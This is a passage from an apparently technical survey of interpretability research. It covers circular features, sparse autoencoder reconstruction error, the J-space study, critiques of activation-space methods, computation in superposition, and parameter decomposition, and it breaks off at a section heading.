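Prieto and colleagues think that not every circle comes from correlations. They distinguish features that record whether something is present from those that record a value, such as an angle or a coordinate. To study the second kind, they trained a network to predict the direction of one American city from another, such as north-west. No pair of cities appeared more than once in the data, so the network had no correlations between cities to copy. Linear probes still recovered the coordinates of cities left out of the probes' training, explaining 98% of the variance on average, and the projected points formed a map.

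They then removed parts of the activations to see which ones the network needed, and did the same for a network trained on modular addition, where the values are sines and cosines.

| Part of the activation kept | Accuracy on cities | Accuracy on modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 100% |
| Only the directions for the values | 93% | 94% |
| Everything except those directions | 22% | 3% |

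A map or circle that appears without correlations, and that the network can't do without, is probably a value the network computes with.

The experiments on Mistral and Llama don't settle which account applies to the days. Moving an activation to Tuesday's point on the circle is the same edit whether that point means "the day is number 1" or "the Tuesday feature is on". Engels and colleagues also moved activations to points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle. A network that picked the strongest of seven separate features would also behave this way, because changing an activation's length doesn't change which of the seven directions it is closest to. Even "very late on Monday" could be represented by the Monday feature with a little of the Tuesday feature added.

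A better experiment would vary the correlations and the task separately. Researchers could train four small language models on copies of the same text, replacing the month names with random ones in two copies so that neighbouring months no longer tend to occur together. They would then add calendar sums to one copy of each kind, with every combination of month and delay equally common. If the circle comes from correlations, it should appear in both models trained with the original month names and not in the other two. If it comes from arithmetic, it should appear in both models trained on sums. Widening the models would be a second check, because extra dimensions should weaken a circle that saves space but not one that the network uses to add.

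The character count is a more convincing case of a value. A line can't have 42 and 43 characters at the same point, so there is no obvious pattern of counts occurring together that their arrangement could reflect. One attention head also turns all the counts by the same amount, which lets it work for any line width. That would be a strange coincidence if the counts were 150 unrelated features. The rippled shape is weaker evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues reproduced similar ripples in a simulation where points in six dimensions only attracted their neighbours and repelled the rest.

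### A different unit, or no units?

None of this refutes additivity. Bhalla and colleagues write an activation as

a = (a point on one manifold) + (a point on another) + …

with only a few manifolds involved on each input. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, this is the usual sum of directions. If one is a circle, its contribution still lies in a plane, so two fixed directions are enough to write it down. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in this sense. What fails is the assumption that the number along each direction means something by itself.

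Allowing units with more than one dimension makes the claim that activations decompose into units easier to satisfy. If a unit can have any number of dimensions, the whole layer counts as one unit and every activation decomposes into it. Similarly, we can draw a single curve through all the activations we have recorded if any curve counts as a unit. To avoid this, the units need few dimensions and smooth shapes, and we need a reason not to split them further. Engels and colleagues' definition provides such a reason, but bases it only on the statistics of the activations.

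Replacing directions with planes doesn't help to read the recurrent networks that stored symbols by magnitude. These networks store the first and second symbols in the same directions at different sizes, so no subspace contains one without the other.

Where a manifold exists, the main argument for treating it as the unit is that it gives a shorter description. Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two views of the same object. An account of the line-breaking heads based on latents has to list how each latent for the count interacts with each latent for the width, while one based on curves only has to describe a single rotation. They call the extra length of the latent account a complexity tax. However, they found the curve only after studying the latents. Their first attempt, which used probes for a single number, failed partly because they hadn't realised that the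 model tracks the count and the width separately. To describe the curve, they also needed a quantity they could measure for every token, which is much harder to find for something like irony.

#### Dictionaries with richer units

The simplest approach is to train an ordinary dictionary and group its atoms afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this can miss a manifold, because the atoms that together capture it may be perpendicular, and atoms for distant patches of it can point in very different directions. They fitted a statistical model of which latents are active together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one is active. In a test with three latents each for days, colours and temperature, the model separated the three groups clearly, but cosine similarity did not. Applied to a whole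 dictionary, the model found a group that seems to track how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping a workaround, because one latent can contribute to several manifolds.

Researchers could also build the groups into the training. Suppose a dictionary has a pair of atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose values z₁ and z₂ can be negative, and the penalty is √(z₁² + z₂²) for the pair instead of a separate penalty for each value. The penalty for every day is then exactly 1, the same as with one atom per day, so using seven atoms no longer gives a lower penalty than using two. But someone has to choose the group size in advance. Pairs would suit the days but not the character count, which needs six dimensions.

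In 2025, Dooms and Gauderis looked for manifolds using a bilinear autoencoder, which multiplies weighted sums of the activation together. These products can describe shapes that a single weighted sum can't. For example, x² + y² is 1 for every day on the circle.

Other dictionaries use points as their units and rebuild an activation as a weighted average of nearby points. This works for a single curve, but Bhalla and colleagues prove that it can't separate two manifolds that are active together. If an activation is the sum of a day and a temperature, each point has to represent a combination, such as a cold Tuesday. With seven days and seven temperatures, that takes 49 points instead of 14. One dictionary of this kind, SpaDE, explained about 62% of the variance in Llama's activations, while most of the ordinary dictionaries explained about 85%.

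## How much do the units account for?

Most of the ordinary dictionaries that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama explained about 85% of the variance in its activations, which is not the same as explaining 85% of what the layer does. Researchers measure completeness in at least three ways, and a dictionary can do well on one and badly on another.

### Variance, paths and behaviour

The simplest measure is the share of variance that a dictionary explains, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. It doesn't measure how the network uses the activations. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two independent numbers, the first either 3 or −3 and the second either 1 or −1, with equal probability. Their variances are 9 and 1, so a dictionary that reconstructs only the first number explains 90% of the variance. If the next layer uses only the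 second number, the dictionary captures nothing that layer uses.

Circuit tracing provides another measure, the replacement score. Researchers replace parts of a model with latents and draw a graph of how the latents influence each other, from the input tokens to the output. The graph also includes error terms for whatever the latents fail to reconstruct. The replacement score is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that pass through no error terms.

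Researchers can also measure behaviour, for example by putting the rebuilt activations back into the model and checking how much worse its predictions get. They usually compare this with the effect of removing the activation altogether, and the result depends on how they remove it. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with rebuilt activations, 10 with the activation set to zero and 5 with it set to its average. The dictionary preserves 1 − 0.3/8 = 96% of the performance if removal means setting the activation to zero, and 1 − 0.3/3 = 90% if it means setting it to its average. Shi and colleagues found both methods in published work.

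They also collected the best-known figures for how much dictionaries explain:

| Measure | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Variance rebuilt | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer, 2024 | at least 65% with each of three dictionaries |
| Variance still missing from an infinitely large dictionary, by extrapolation | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 19% |
| Weighted paths that avoid error terms | an 18-layer model, 10 million latents, 2025 | 61% |
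| Prompts for which the graph gave a satisfying explanation | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 2025 | about 25%, in the researchers' own judgement |

These percentages have different denominators, so we can't conclude from the table that circuits are less complete than dictionaries, or that completeness fell between 2024 and 2025.

### Does the error level off?

If the missing variance consisted only of features that the dictionary was too small to include, a large enough dictionary should remove it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with public autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B that have about 60 latents active on each input. Shi and colleagues give the fitted curve for a dictionary with n latents as

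unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents, 25% for 131,072, 22% for about a million and 19% for a billion. Each doubling of the number of latents cuts the excess over the 18.6% floor by about a fifth.

Gao and colleagues had earlier found that they needed a constant term to fit the errors of their own autoencoders. They suggested that activations contain a part with no sparse structure, such as Gaussian noise, which has no preferred directions. As a control, they trained autoencoders on Gaussian data with the same number of dimensions. According to Shi and colleagues, the error fell as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2. Doubling the number of latents therefore removed about 3% of the error on noise and 16% on GPT-2. A component that shrinks by only 3% per doubling would look almost constant over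 the range of sizes that are practical to train.

The floor is an extrapolation, though, and a curve without one can look much the same. A plain power law that matches the fitted curve at 16,384 latents and at about a million gives 26% at 131,072, compared with 25% for the fitted curve. At a billion latents, the plain power law would give 12% and the fitted curve 19%, and with more latents the plain power law would keep falling toward zero. You would need precise measurements to choose between them.

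Even if the reconstruction error has a floor, that floor would apply only to this kind of dictionary at this level of sparsity. Engels and colleagues found that part of the error shrinks when more latents are active, and a method with different units might reconstruct what these autoencoders can't.

### What the error contains

Some of the error comes from rare features that the dictionary hasn't learned, as in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests. Latents that never fire make this worse, because they take up places in the dictionary without helping to reconstruct the activations.

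Some of the reconstruction error is shrinkage. Suppose a feature has the value 3, its atom is exactly right, and the sparsity penalty is 0.4 times the latent's value v. Training minimises (3 − v)² + 0.4v, which is lowest at v = 2.8, so the dictionary underestimates the feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measured this in a toy model by keeping the same latents active and recalculating their values. For an autoencoder trained with a penalty, the values rose by 22.5% on average and the squared error fell by 91%. For one that keeps a fixed number of latents active, the average value hardly changed. Modern designs have less shrinkage, but the rebuilt activations for Gemma 2 are still about 10% too short.

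Training may leave out dense structure, such as a layer's representation of position in the text, which changes on every token, even though a single direction could represent it. A latent for position would be active all the time, so it would either incur the penalty on every input or permanently take up one of the 60 places.

Curved features also contribute to the error, because a few flat pieces only approximate a curve. But more atoms approximate it more closely, so curvature alone doesn't imply an error floor.

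### Predicting the error from the activation

Engels and colleagues tried to distinguish these sources without knowing the true features. They fit linear regressions on 150,000 activations to predict an autoencoder's error from the original activation, then tested the predictions on about 97,000 other activations.

A simple case shows why this might work. Suppose a layer has three features at right angles and the dictionary has learned only the first two. The activation (2, 0, 5) leaves the error (0, 0, 5). A linear map can predict this error perfectly by keeping the third number and discarding the others. If the third feature is always either 0 or 5, the squared length of the error is also predictable, since it equals 5 times the third number.

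Suppose the dictionary has the third atom, but its latent fires only when the feature exceeds 1. The error is 0.8 when the feature is 0.8, and 0 when the feature is 5. No linear map can predict this error exactly. So a linear map should predict most of the error from missing features, but less of the error from encoder mistakes.

The regressions explained 70–95% of the variance in the error's squared length and 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself, averaged over its coordinates. Shrinkage wasn't the main reason they fit, because it would make the predicted errors point in almost the same direction as the activations, and their cosine similarity was only about 0.5. Larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

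At a fixed level of sparsity, the predictable part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size, which suggests that it doesn't consist of features that a larger dictionary would capture. New autoencoders trained on each part supported this only weakly, since they left 59% of the unpredictable part unexplained, compared with 54% of the predictable part.

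If the unpredictable part came mainly from an encoder choosing the wrong latents, a better encoder should reduce it. Engels and colleagues kept the same atoms and used a slower search to choose their values. This cut the total error by 3–5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. Perhaps the atoms are slightly wrong, or some of the unpredictable part was already in the activation.

The method for separating the two parts also depends on what activations are like. It worked on artificial activations built from the atoms of a real autoencoder, but not on artificial activations made by summing random directions. I therefore trust the finding that the error has structure more than any estimate of how much of the error comes from each source.

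### Error terms in circuits

Small errors can add up when a computation passes through many layers. In their circuit-tracing report, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of transcoder. A transcoder is a dictionary that learns to predict what one part of a layer adds to the residual stream, instead of copying an activation. One version had a separate transcoder for each layer, while the other had the same total number of latents but let them contribute to later layers too.

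The second version raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61. A related score for individual steps in the graph rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, so the latents accounted for only slightly more at each step, but the average path shortened from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If the step scores were independent probabilities of avoiding an error, the share of paths without errors would be 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 in the first version and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 in the second. These are close to the reported replacement scores, so most of the improvement probably came from shorter paths.

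For a given prompt, researchers set the error terms to whatever makes the replacement match the model, so the graph reproduces the model's output exactly even if it leaves much of the computation unexplained. Deleting the error terms is more informative. Shi and colleagues report that Marks and colleagues (2025) severely disrupted the model when they deleted the error terms for the residual stream. Deleting those for attention heads and neurons did less damage.

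This suggests those dictionaries are incomplete, because the model depends on what they left out. Engels and colleagues found that the outputs of dictionaries for earlier parts of the network could predict up to about 10% of a later dictionary's error. So some of the missing material may be traceable to known units, but most of it hasn't been traced yet.

### Large directions that do little

A dictionary can also use many latents for a direction that the network barely uses, because that direction has high variance. Shi and colleagues describe a case from Braun and colleagues (2024), who took the highest-variance direction at one point in a model and replaced the value along it with the value from another input. This had almost no effect on the output, except at the first position in the text. Yet a dictionary trained to rebuild activations used 593 latents for that direction, while one trained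 to preserve the model's output used two.

The 593 latents may have accurately described how the activations varied. If so, they would improve the variance score and could even have good labels, but removing them from an account of the model's behaviour should make that account almost no less accurate.

### A small component with a large effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Gurnee and colleagues, provides the opposite case. It examines what a model is ready to put into words. For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change to an activation affects the chance of producing that token now or later, averaged over a thousand prompts. The J-space is their name for the set of activations that can be built from a few of the resulting directions, one per token.

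Each concept's vector was the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept's name, minus the average activation for 100 other concepts. The vector's J-space part, which is as much of it as could be rebuilt from 16 of the token directions, typically accounted for 6–7% of its variance.

Next, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped either the J-space part or the remainder of the vector for its choice with the same part of the vector for another item. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped the remainder.

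This striking difference needs two qualifications. First, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size. A part with 6–7% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so rescaling made it nearly four times larger relative to the remainder. The result shows that J-space directions have more effect for their size. It doesn't show that the small part would have had this much effect at its natural strength. Second, the researchers chose these directions for their effect on the model's output, so it isn't surprising that they affect which word it names.

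A second experiment is less open to the objection about naming. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider without mentioning it. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for such unspoken steps, using other prompts that implied the same steps. The J-space part of these vectors explained about 10–15% of their variance. Across 90 prompts, swapping that part for another step's changed the model's top answer to match the new step 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the researchers stopped it from changing the J-space indirectly.

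The J-space matters more for some tasks than for others. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage, asked it to name a famous author in the passage's language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they made the same swap while asking the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the strongest J-space directions barely affected sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions, while heavy removal reduced accuracy on multi-step questions nearly to zero.

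So no single number can describe how important a component is. The same 10% of an activation could be essential for working out an unstated fact but irrelevant to continuing a sentence. Shi and colleagues add that the study is self-published and uses proprietary models, and that they could find no replication of it.

### Latents that never fire

Absorption is one reason a latent with the right atom can fail to activate when its feature is present. Bal's toy model in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows a second reason, which can apply even when no feature implies another.

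The model had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions along the same line, as in the code for two features in one dimension. The autoencoder learned an atom pointing along feature 1. Bal's matching rule ignored signs, so this atom also counted as a nearly perfect match for feature 8, with a cosine of 0.9997. But a latent can't be negative, and this atom's latent fired on every test input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8.

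Ablating the latent when feature 8 was present had no effect, but forcing it to a negative value produced feature 8 in the output. A researcher could therefore use the latent to steer feature 8 but not to detect it. When feature 8 appears, either other latents have to reconstruct it or it ends up in the reconstruction error.

This explains both silent latents among the 22 matches in the good dictionary. A matching rule that took sign into account would have rejected them. The count of 17 silent latents in the degraded dictionary also exaggerates the problem, because most of those matches were poor. Bal names only one with a cosine above 0.9. In a more carefully controlled rerun, 18 features had a match that close, and three of the matching latents never fired. A small check on GPT-2 with a looser threshold of 0.5 found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the matching latents was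 silent. These counts are too small to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

### Could the missing tenth matter most?

The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations studied. A dictionary that rebuilds 90% of the variance could in principle omit the whole J-space, and lose much of the model's ability to reason in several steps, but nobody has shown that dictionaries do this. Gurnee and colleagues found that only a small fraction of latents have atoms aligned with the J-space. However, a few latents could be enough to rebuild such a small component, and atoms that aren't individually aligned with it could still rebuild it together.

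Some evidence suggests that a dictionary's error matters about as much as an ordinary change of the same size to the activations. In 2024 Wes Gurnee found that replacing activations with rebuilt ones harmed a model's predictions more than adding random errors of the same size, which seemed to show that dictionaries were leaving out something special. But random errors are a weak comparison, because a network may ignore most random directions. Engels and colleagues recount that later studies instead moved activations towards other real activations, and the difference disappeared.

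Engels and colleagues also restored the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error separately in Gemma 2 9B. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. This is some evidence that neither part contains a tiny but crucial component, and it means the unpredictable part isn't just noise the model can do without. But the experiment compared the two parts only with each other, not with what the dictionary had rebuilt. It also averaged over ordinary text, where most predictions may not need the J-space.

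Another reply is that better dictionaries can include what current ones omit. Training them on the model's output addresses the wasted latents. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents. This would probably improve reconstruction, but unless someone could also say what the channel contains, it would only move the unexplained part of the activation from the error into the dictionary.

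A more direct test would combine the two lines of work. Researchers could replace a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions, then test the model on both ordinary text and questions with an unstated intermediate step. Next, they could restore only the J-space part of the error and, as a control, an equally large part from outside J-space. If restoring the J-space part corrected the multi-step answers and restoring the control part didn't, the dictionary would have omitted something small that the model needs for reasoning, even if average loss had barely changed.

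## Does the network compute with these units?

Even a dictionary that captured everything in the activations could divide them differently from the way the network does. To show that the network uses a unit, we need evidence that later layers compute with it. A successful probe doesn't provide this, because the network may not use the information the probe detects.

Steering is a better test, but it can mislead too. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers and the next layer uses only the first. If a dictionary contains the atom (0.8, 0.6), adding 5 times this atom raises the first number by 4 and changes the output. The edit works only because the atom overlaps with (1, 0), the direction the network uses. We can't tell from this experiment that the atom's second component has no effect.

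### Structure in the data or structure in the model

Chughtai and Bushnaq turned this worry into a general argument in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They distinguish features of the activations, which give a short description of the activations at one layer, from features of the model, which give a simple account of how the whole network computes its output. Their argument has four premises.

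1. The data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn to use.
2. Activations are transformations of the inputs, so many unused regularities survive in them.
3. A dictionary trained on one layer's activations has no information about what later layers do with them.
4. Some of the structure of the computation doesn't show in any one layer's activations.

They conclude that such a dictionary will probably find features of the activations instead of features of the model.

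The first two premises are hard to dispute. Suppose a network computes a function of two inputs, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. If every pair in the data lies on one complicated curve, the activations will lie on a curve too, and a researcher may mistake that curve for something the network learned. Heap and colleagues tested an extreme case, the copies with random weights, which had learned nothing but whose latents still had accurate descriptions.

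For the third premise, Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a curve in ten dimensions that a dictionary covers with 500 atoms. The network might divide the same curve into 100 pieces, most of them coarser than the dictionary's and a few much finer. The activations don't show which parts of the curve matter to later layers. Similarly, a dictionary may learn "blue square" even though later layers read colour and shape separately.

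Their example for the fourth premise is a layer that computes x². In a small version, x is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and three neurons output ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2). The next layer adds these outputs with weights 1, 2 and 2. When x is 3, the neurons output (3, 2, 1) and the result is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. When x is 2, they output (2, 1, 0) and the result is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4.

The next layer uses only the activation's component along (1, 2, 2), so it would also compute 9 from (5, 3, −1). When x is 1, this direction accounts for 11% of the activation's squared length. A dictionary with one atom for each nonzero value of x would rebuild every activation exactly, and its latents would have perfect labels, such as "x is 3", but none of its atoms would point along (1, 2, 2).

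#### Replies

Several commenters on the essay replied that interventions can distinguish the two kinds of feature. The authors agreed that interventions provide some evidence but asked how a researcher would tell a true feature from a direction that merely has a high cosine similarity to one, as the atom (0.8, 0.6) does.

Another commenter thought the distinction mattered less than the authors claimed. If "red square" and "red circle" cover everything that can be red, then together they influence later layers exactly as "red" does, and a researcher who finds them has translated the network's state into human terms. The authors replied that the same defence would work for neurons. Every feature is some combination of neurons, so someone who studies later layers closely enough can always work out the network's units from the neurons. In their view, finding those units is the whole task of a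 decomposition.

This is a good answer about what the network computes with, but the commenter is right that a translation can be useful without matching the network's own units. Knowing that a network represents red squares at all would be useful, and we couldn't learn that from a list of neuron values.

A third group pointed to methods that already use activations from more than one layer. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the neurons is always (1, 2, 2), which gives the right direction immediately. Chughtai and Bushnaq say this supports their argument, since gradients contain information that the activations don't. Transcoders also use two sites, but one commenter gave an example where they fail. If a layer only rotates a plane in which the data lie on a curve, a transcoder will still learn pieces of the curve. Chughtai and Bushnaq accepted this and doubted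 that the ordinary version of any public method handled all of their examples.

They also said they had no conclusive argument, and the evidence on real networks is mixed. One dictionary used 593 latents for a direction with almost no effect on the output, which fits their account well. But far fewer latents recurred from run to run in the random copy of GPT-2 than in the trained one, so dictionaries do capture something the network learned in training. The argument establishes that activations alone can't determine which units a network uses. Toy examples don't show how often dictionaries get those units wrong.

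### Half a million answers from ten thousand neurons

In Chughtai and Bushnaq's harder version of the x² example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, using ten neurons for each. The groups of neurons have to overlap, and so do the directions that matter. A layer that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons is doing computation in superposition. This goes beyond storing more features than dimensions, because the layer has to produce values that weren't in its input.

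Shi and colleagues describe a simple method, found by Hänni and colleagues (2024), for a layer to compute whether both properties in each pair are present. Each input is 1 if its property is present and 0 if it is absent. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 0 if one of its inputs is present, 1 if two are, and 2 if three are. The average output of all the neurons connected to both A and B is the readout for "A and B".

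Suppose four neurons connect to both, and one of these also connects to C.

| Present | Outputs of the four neurons | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| A and C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 |
| A, B and C | 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 |

A cut at 0.5 gives the right answer every time.

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, which form 499,500 pairs, and 10,000 neurons, each connected to a random tenth of the inputs. Any two inputs share about 100 neurons, and about ten of those also connect to any given third input. So if only A and C are present, the reading for "A and B" is usually about 0.1. Ten thousand neurons can replace the half a million that would be needed with one neuron per pair, and each contributes to nearly 5,000 of the answers.

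This works only when few inputs are present at once. If A and ten others are present without B, each shared neuron connects to one of the ten on average, so the reading is about 1, a false alarm.

Hänni and colleagues proved that if we fix the number of inputs present and the permitted error, the width only has to grow with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. But as Shi and colleagues point out, that power is about 25 billion for a million inputs. The theorem shows that the trick works in principle, but we can learn little from it about practical sizes. If the inputs arrive in superposition, the width has to grow roughly with the square root of their number. The small errors also become a problem when later layers compute with the results, so Hänni and colleagues alternate computing layers with layers that round the values back towards 0 and 1.

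### Why computing takes more room than storing

If only a few features are ever active together, a layer can store d′ yes-or-no features in a width proportional to log d′. Adler and Shavit (2024) showed that computing them can require far more width. They considered a network design that must be able to compute any ordered list of d′ ANDs, given suitable weights.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. The outputs can be ordered in d′! ways, and each ordering needs different weights, so the weights must be able to hold about log₂(d′!) bits, which is roughly d′ log d′. With a fixed number of layers and fixed bits per weight, a network of width m holds about m² bits, so m must be at least about √(d′ log d′).

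For a million outputs, log₂(d′!) is about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes 2.3 million weights, or a width of about 1,500 in a single square layer. Quadrupling the outputs would slightly more than double this width but raise the width needed for storage by only about 10%. For inputs with at most two properties present, Adler and Shavit also constructed networks close to the bound, with a width of about √d′ log d′.

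Adler and Shavit's bound is for a network that has to handle any list of ANDs in any order, whereas Hänni and colleagues' network computes one fixed list, the ANDs of all pairs of inputs. For superposed inputs, the width of the second network grows with the square root of the number of inputs, and so only with the fourth root of the number of ANDs. This doesn't contradict the bound, because a particular function can need much less width than the worst case. The bound still gives a reason to expect that a layer makes many more features readable than its weights could compute if each feature were chosen arbitrarily.

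Some of those readable features can appear without training. Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random one-layer networks make every pairwise AND of their inputs readable. A layer with two inputs and four neurons, one for each combination of signs, illustrates how.

| Present | ReLU(A + B) | ReLU(A − B) | ReLU(B − A) | ReLU(−A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
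| A and B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting half the outputs of the second and third neurons from half the output of the first gives 1 when both inputs are present and 0 otherwise. In a wide random network, about a quarter of the neurons have each of the four possible sign combinations for their weights on the two inputs. Averaging over these neurons makes the interference from other inputs small, with an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√m.

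A probe that finds "in French and about a dog" in a language model may be detecting an unused by-product of the model's nonlinearity.

### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Training can produce computations that share neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. The obvious solution uses two ReLUs per input, one for positive values and one for negative values, but when inputs were rarely nonzero, the network used the same neurons for several inputs. Some neurons excited the wrong outputs, and others cancelled the excess.

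In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set a harder task. A network with 50 ReLU neurons received 100 inputs, most of them zero at any moment, and had to output x + ReLU(x) for each. A residual connection carried x past the neurons, so they only had to compute ReLU(x). The naive solution assigns one neuron to each of 50 inputs and ignores the other 50. The ignored inputs have an average squared error of 1/6 when active and the others have none, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083.

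The trained network did better, which suggested that it computed more than 50 functions. But Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depended less on inputs being rare than computation in superposition should, so they called it compressed computation instead.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the gain to a detail of the architecture. The network first placed its inputs along 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, and two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03. The residual connection therefore delivered something like x₁ + 0.03x₂ where the target contained x₁, and the neurons had to supply ReLU(x₁) − 0.03x₂. With all the inputs included, the task is equivalent to learning

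ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the inputs together.

Without the mixing matrix M, the network no longer beat the naive solution when inputs were rare. When a network trained with M was trained further without it, its loss immediately returned to the naive level. If the network had been computing 100 ReLUs, it should have kept its advantage without M. Random mixing matrices also produced a gain, which grew with the size of their entries up to about 0.03. Bhagat and colleagues couldn't fully explain how the mixing helps. A solution they built by hand from M alone beat the naive loss but didn't beat the trained network's loss.

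#### A different loss

In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that no mixing remained, and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Heimersheim had also worked on the two earlier papers.

A made-up example shows why this could matter. Suppose a network can either handle half of its inputs perfectly and ignore the rest, with an error of 1 on each ignored input, or have an error of 0.8 on all of them. Ignoring half of the inputs gives a lower average squared error (0.5 versus 0.64) but a higher average fourth power of the error (0.5 versus 0.41).

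The trained networks learned only 50 of the 100 functions under squared error. Under every higher power of the error tried, from 2.5 to 8, they computed all 100 about equally well. With the fourth power, the naive solution's loss was about 28 times the trained network's.

The researchers found that each input excites its own group of five to seven neurons, and that each neuron belongs to 10–12 groups. The output weights nearly invert the input weights, so each output draws on the neurons in its own group. When the researchers moved the activity produced by one input to another input's group, the strongest output was always the one for the second input. So the active group identifies the function, as an account based on shared neurons predicts.

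The choice of groups hardly affects the loss. A simplified network with only three adjustable numbers had 1.13 times the trained network's loss when it used the learned groups, and 1.12 times when it used groups designed by hand to overlap as little as possible. In this network the natural units are the hundred functions, and the neurons only implement them.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to compute in superposition. But whether it does depends on the loss, and developers don't train language models on the fourth power of an error. The network also consistently undershoots the correct values, which limits the interference that active inputs cause elsewhere. Nobody has yet traced a comparable code in the middle of a language model.

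### Splitting the weights instead

If activations can't show which directions a network uses, we can look at the weights instead. Parameter decomposition splits the weights into components, only a few of which matter for any one input. Braun and colleagues designed their toy network to test this method.

The three colours in a plane make a simple example. The weights that turn amounts of red, green and blue into an activation are

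| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second number | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

We can split this table into three, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. They add up to the original, and if only red is present, the red table alone gives the same activation as the full table. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition can't find these three components, because they return at most two components for a table with two rows.

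Braun and colleagues' version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components to meet three conditions.

1. *Faithfulness*: the components add up to the network's weights. The loss is the squared difference between the two.
2. *Minimality*: a few components are enough on each input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, keeps the most important ones, runs the network with only those and trains them to reproduce the original output.
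3. *Simplicity*: each component uses as few independent directions and as few layers as possible.

A component can spread over many neurons and layers. Braun and colleagues expect, for example, that the knowledge that the sky is blue corresponds to a single vector in the space of all the weights. Removing that vector should change nothing on inputs unrelated to the sky. Ramsey and colleagues thought their network lacked something similar, a stored state that is active on some occasions but not others. A component might also capture tacit knowledge that no activation represents, such as how a knight moves.

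In the toy model of superposition, the method found one component per feature. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the components' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 with the true ones, but the components were about 6% too short. In the network with 50 neurons, the method found a component for each of the 100 inputs, though less cleanly when the neurons were split between two layers. However, Bhagat and colleagues' findings make it unclear which components the method should have found in those networks. The network trained on the fourth power would be a fairer test, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use it as one.

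#### Random masks

The first version was impractical because every component needed as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many components an input uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore splits each weight matrix into much smaller subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads from one direction and writes to one direction, and a matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

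A small network learns to predict each subcomponent's importance, g, on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by

g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, it can end up anywhere between absent and fully present. Training rewards the masked network for matching the original output and penalizes high values of g. A subcomponent therefore counts as unimportant only if the network can lose any amount of it, in any combination with the others, without a change in output.

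This rule discourages the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. Suppose a network multiplies some number by 2 in every text. A decomposition could split this into a French part with a weight of 2, an English part with a weight of 2 and a remainder of −2, which add up to 2. On French text, the French part alone gives the right answer. But the rule also allows removing the remainder while keeping the English part, and the network then multiplies by 4, so the split fails the test. A single part with a weight of 2 passes on every text.

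The stochastic method recovered the expected mechanisms in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones that the first method had trouble with. It still splits a mechanism that spans several matrices into pieces, which someone then has to group.

#### A language model

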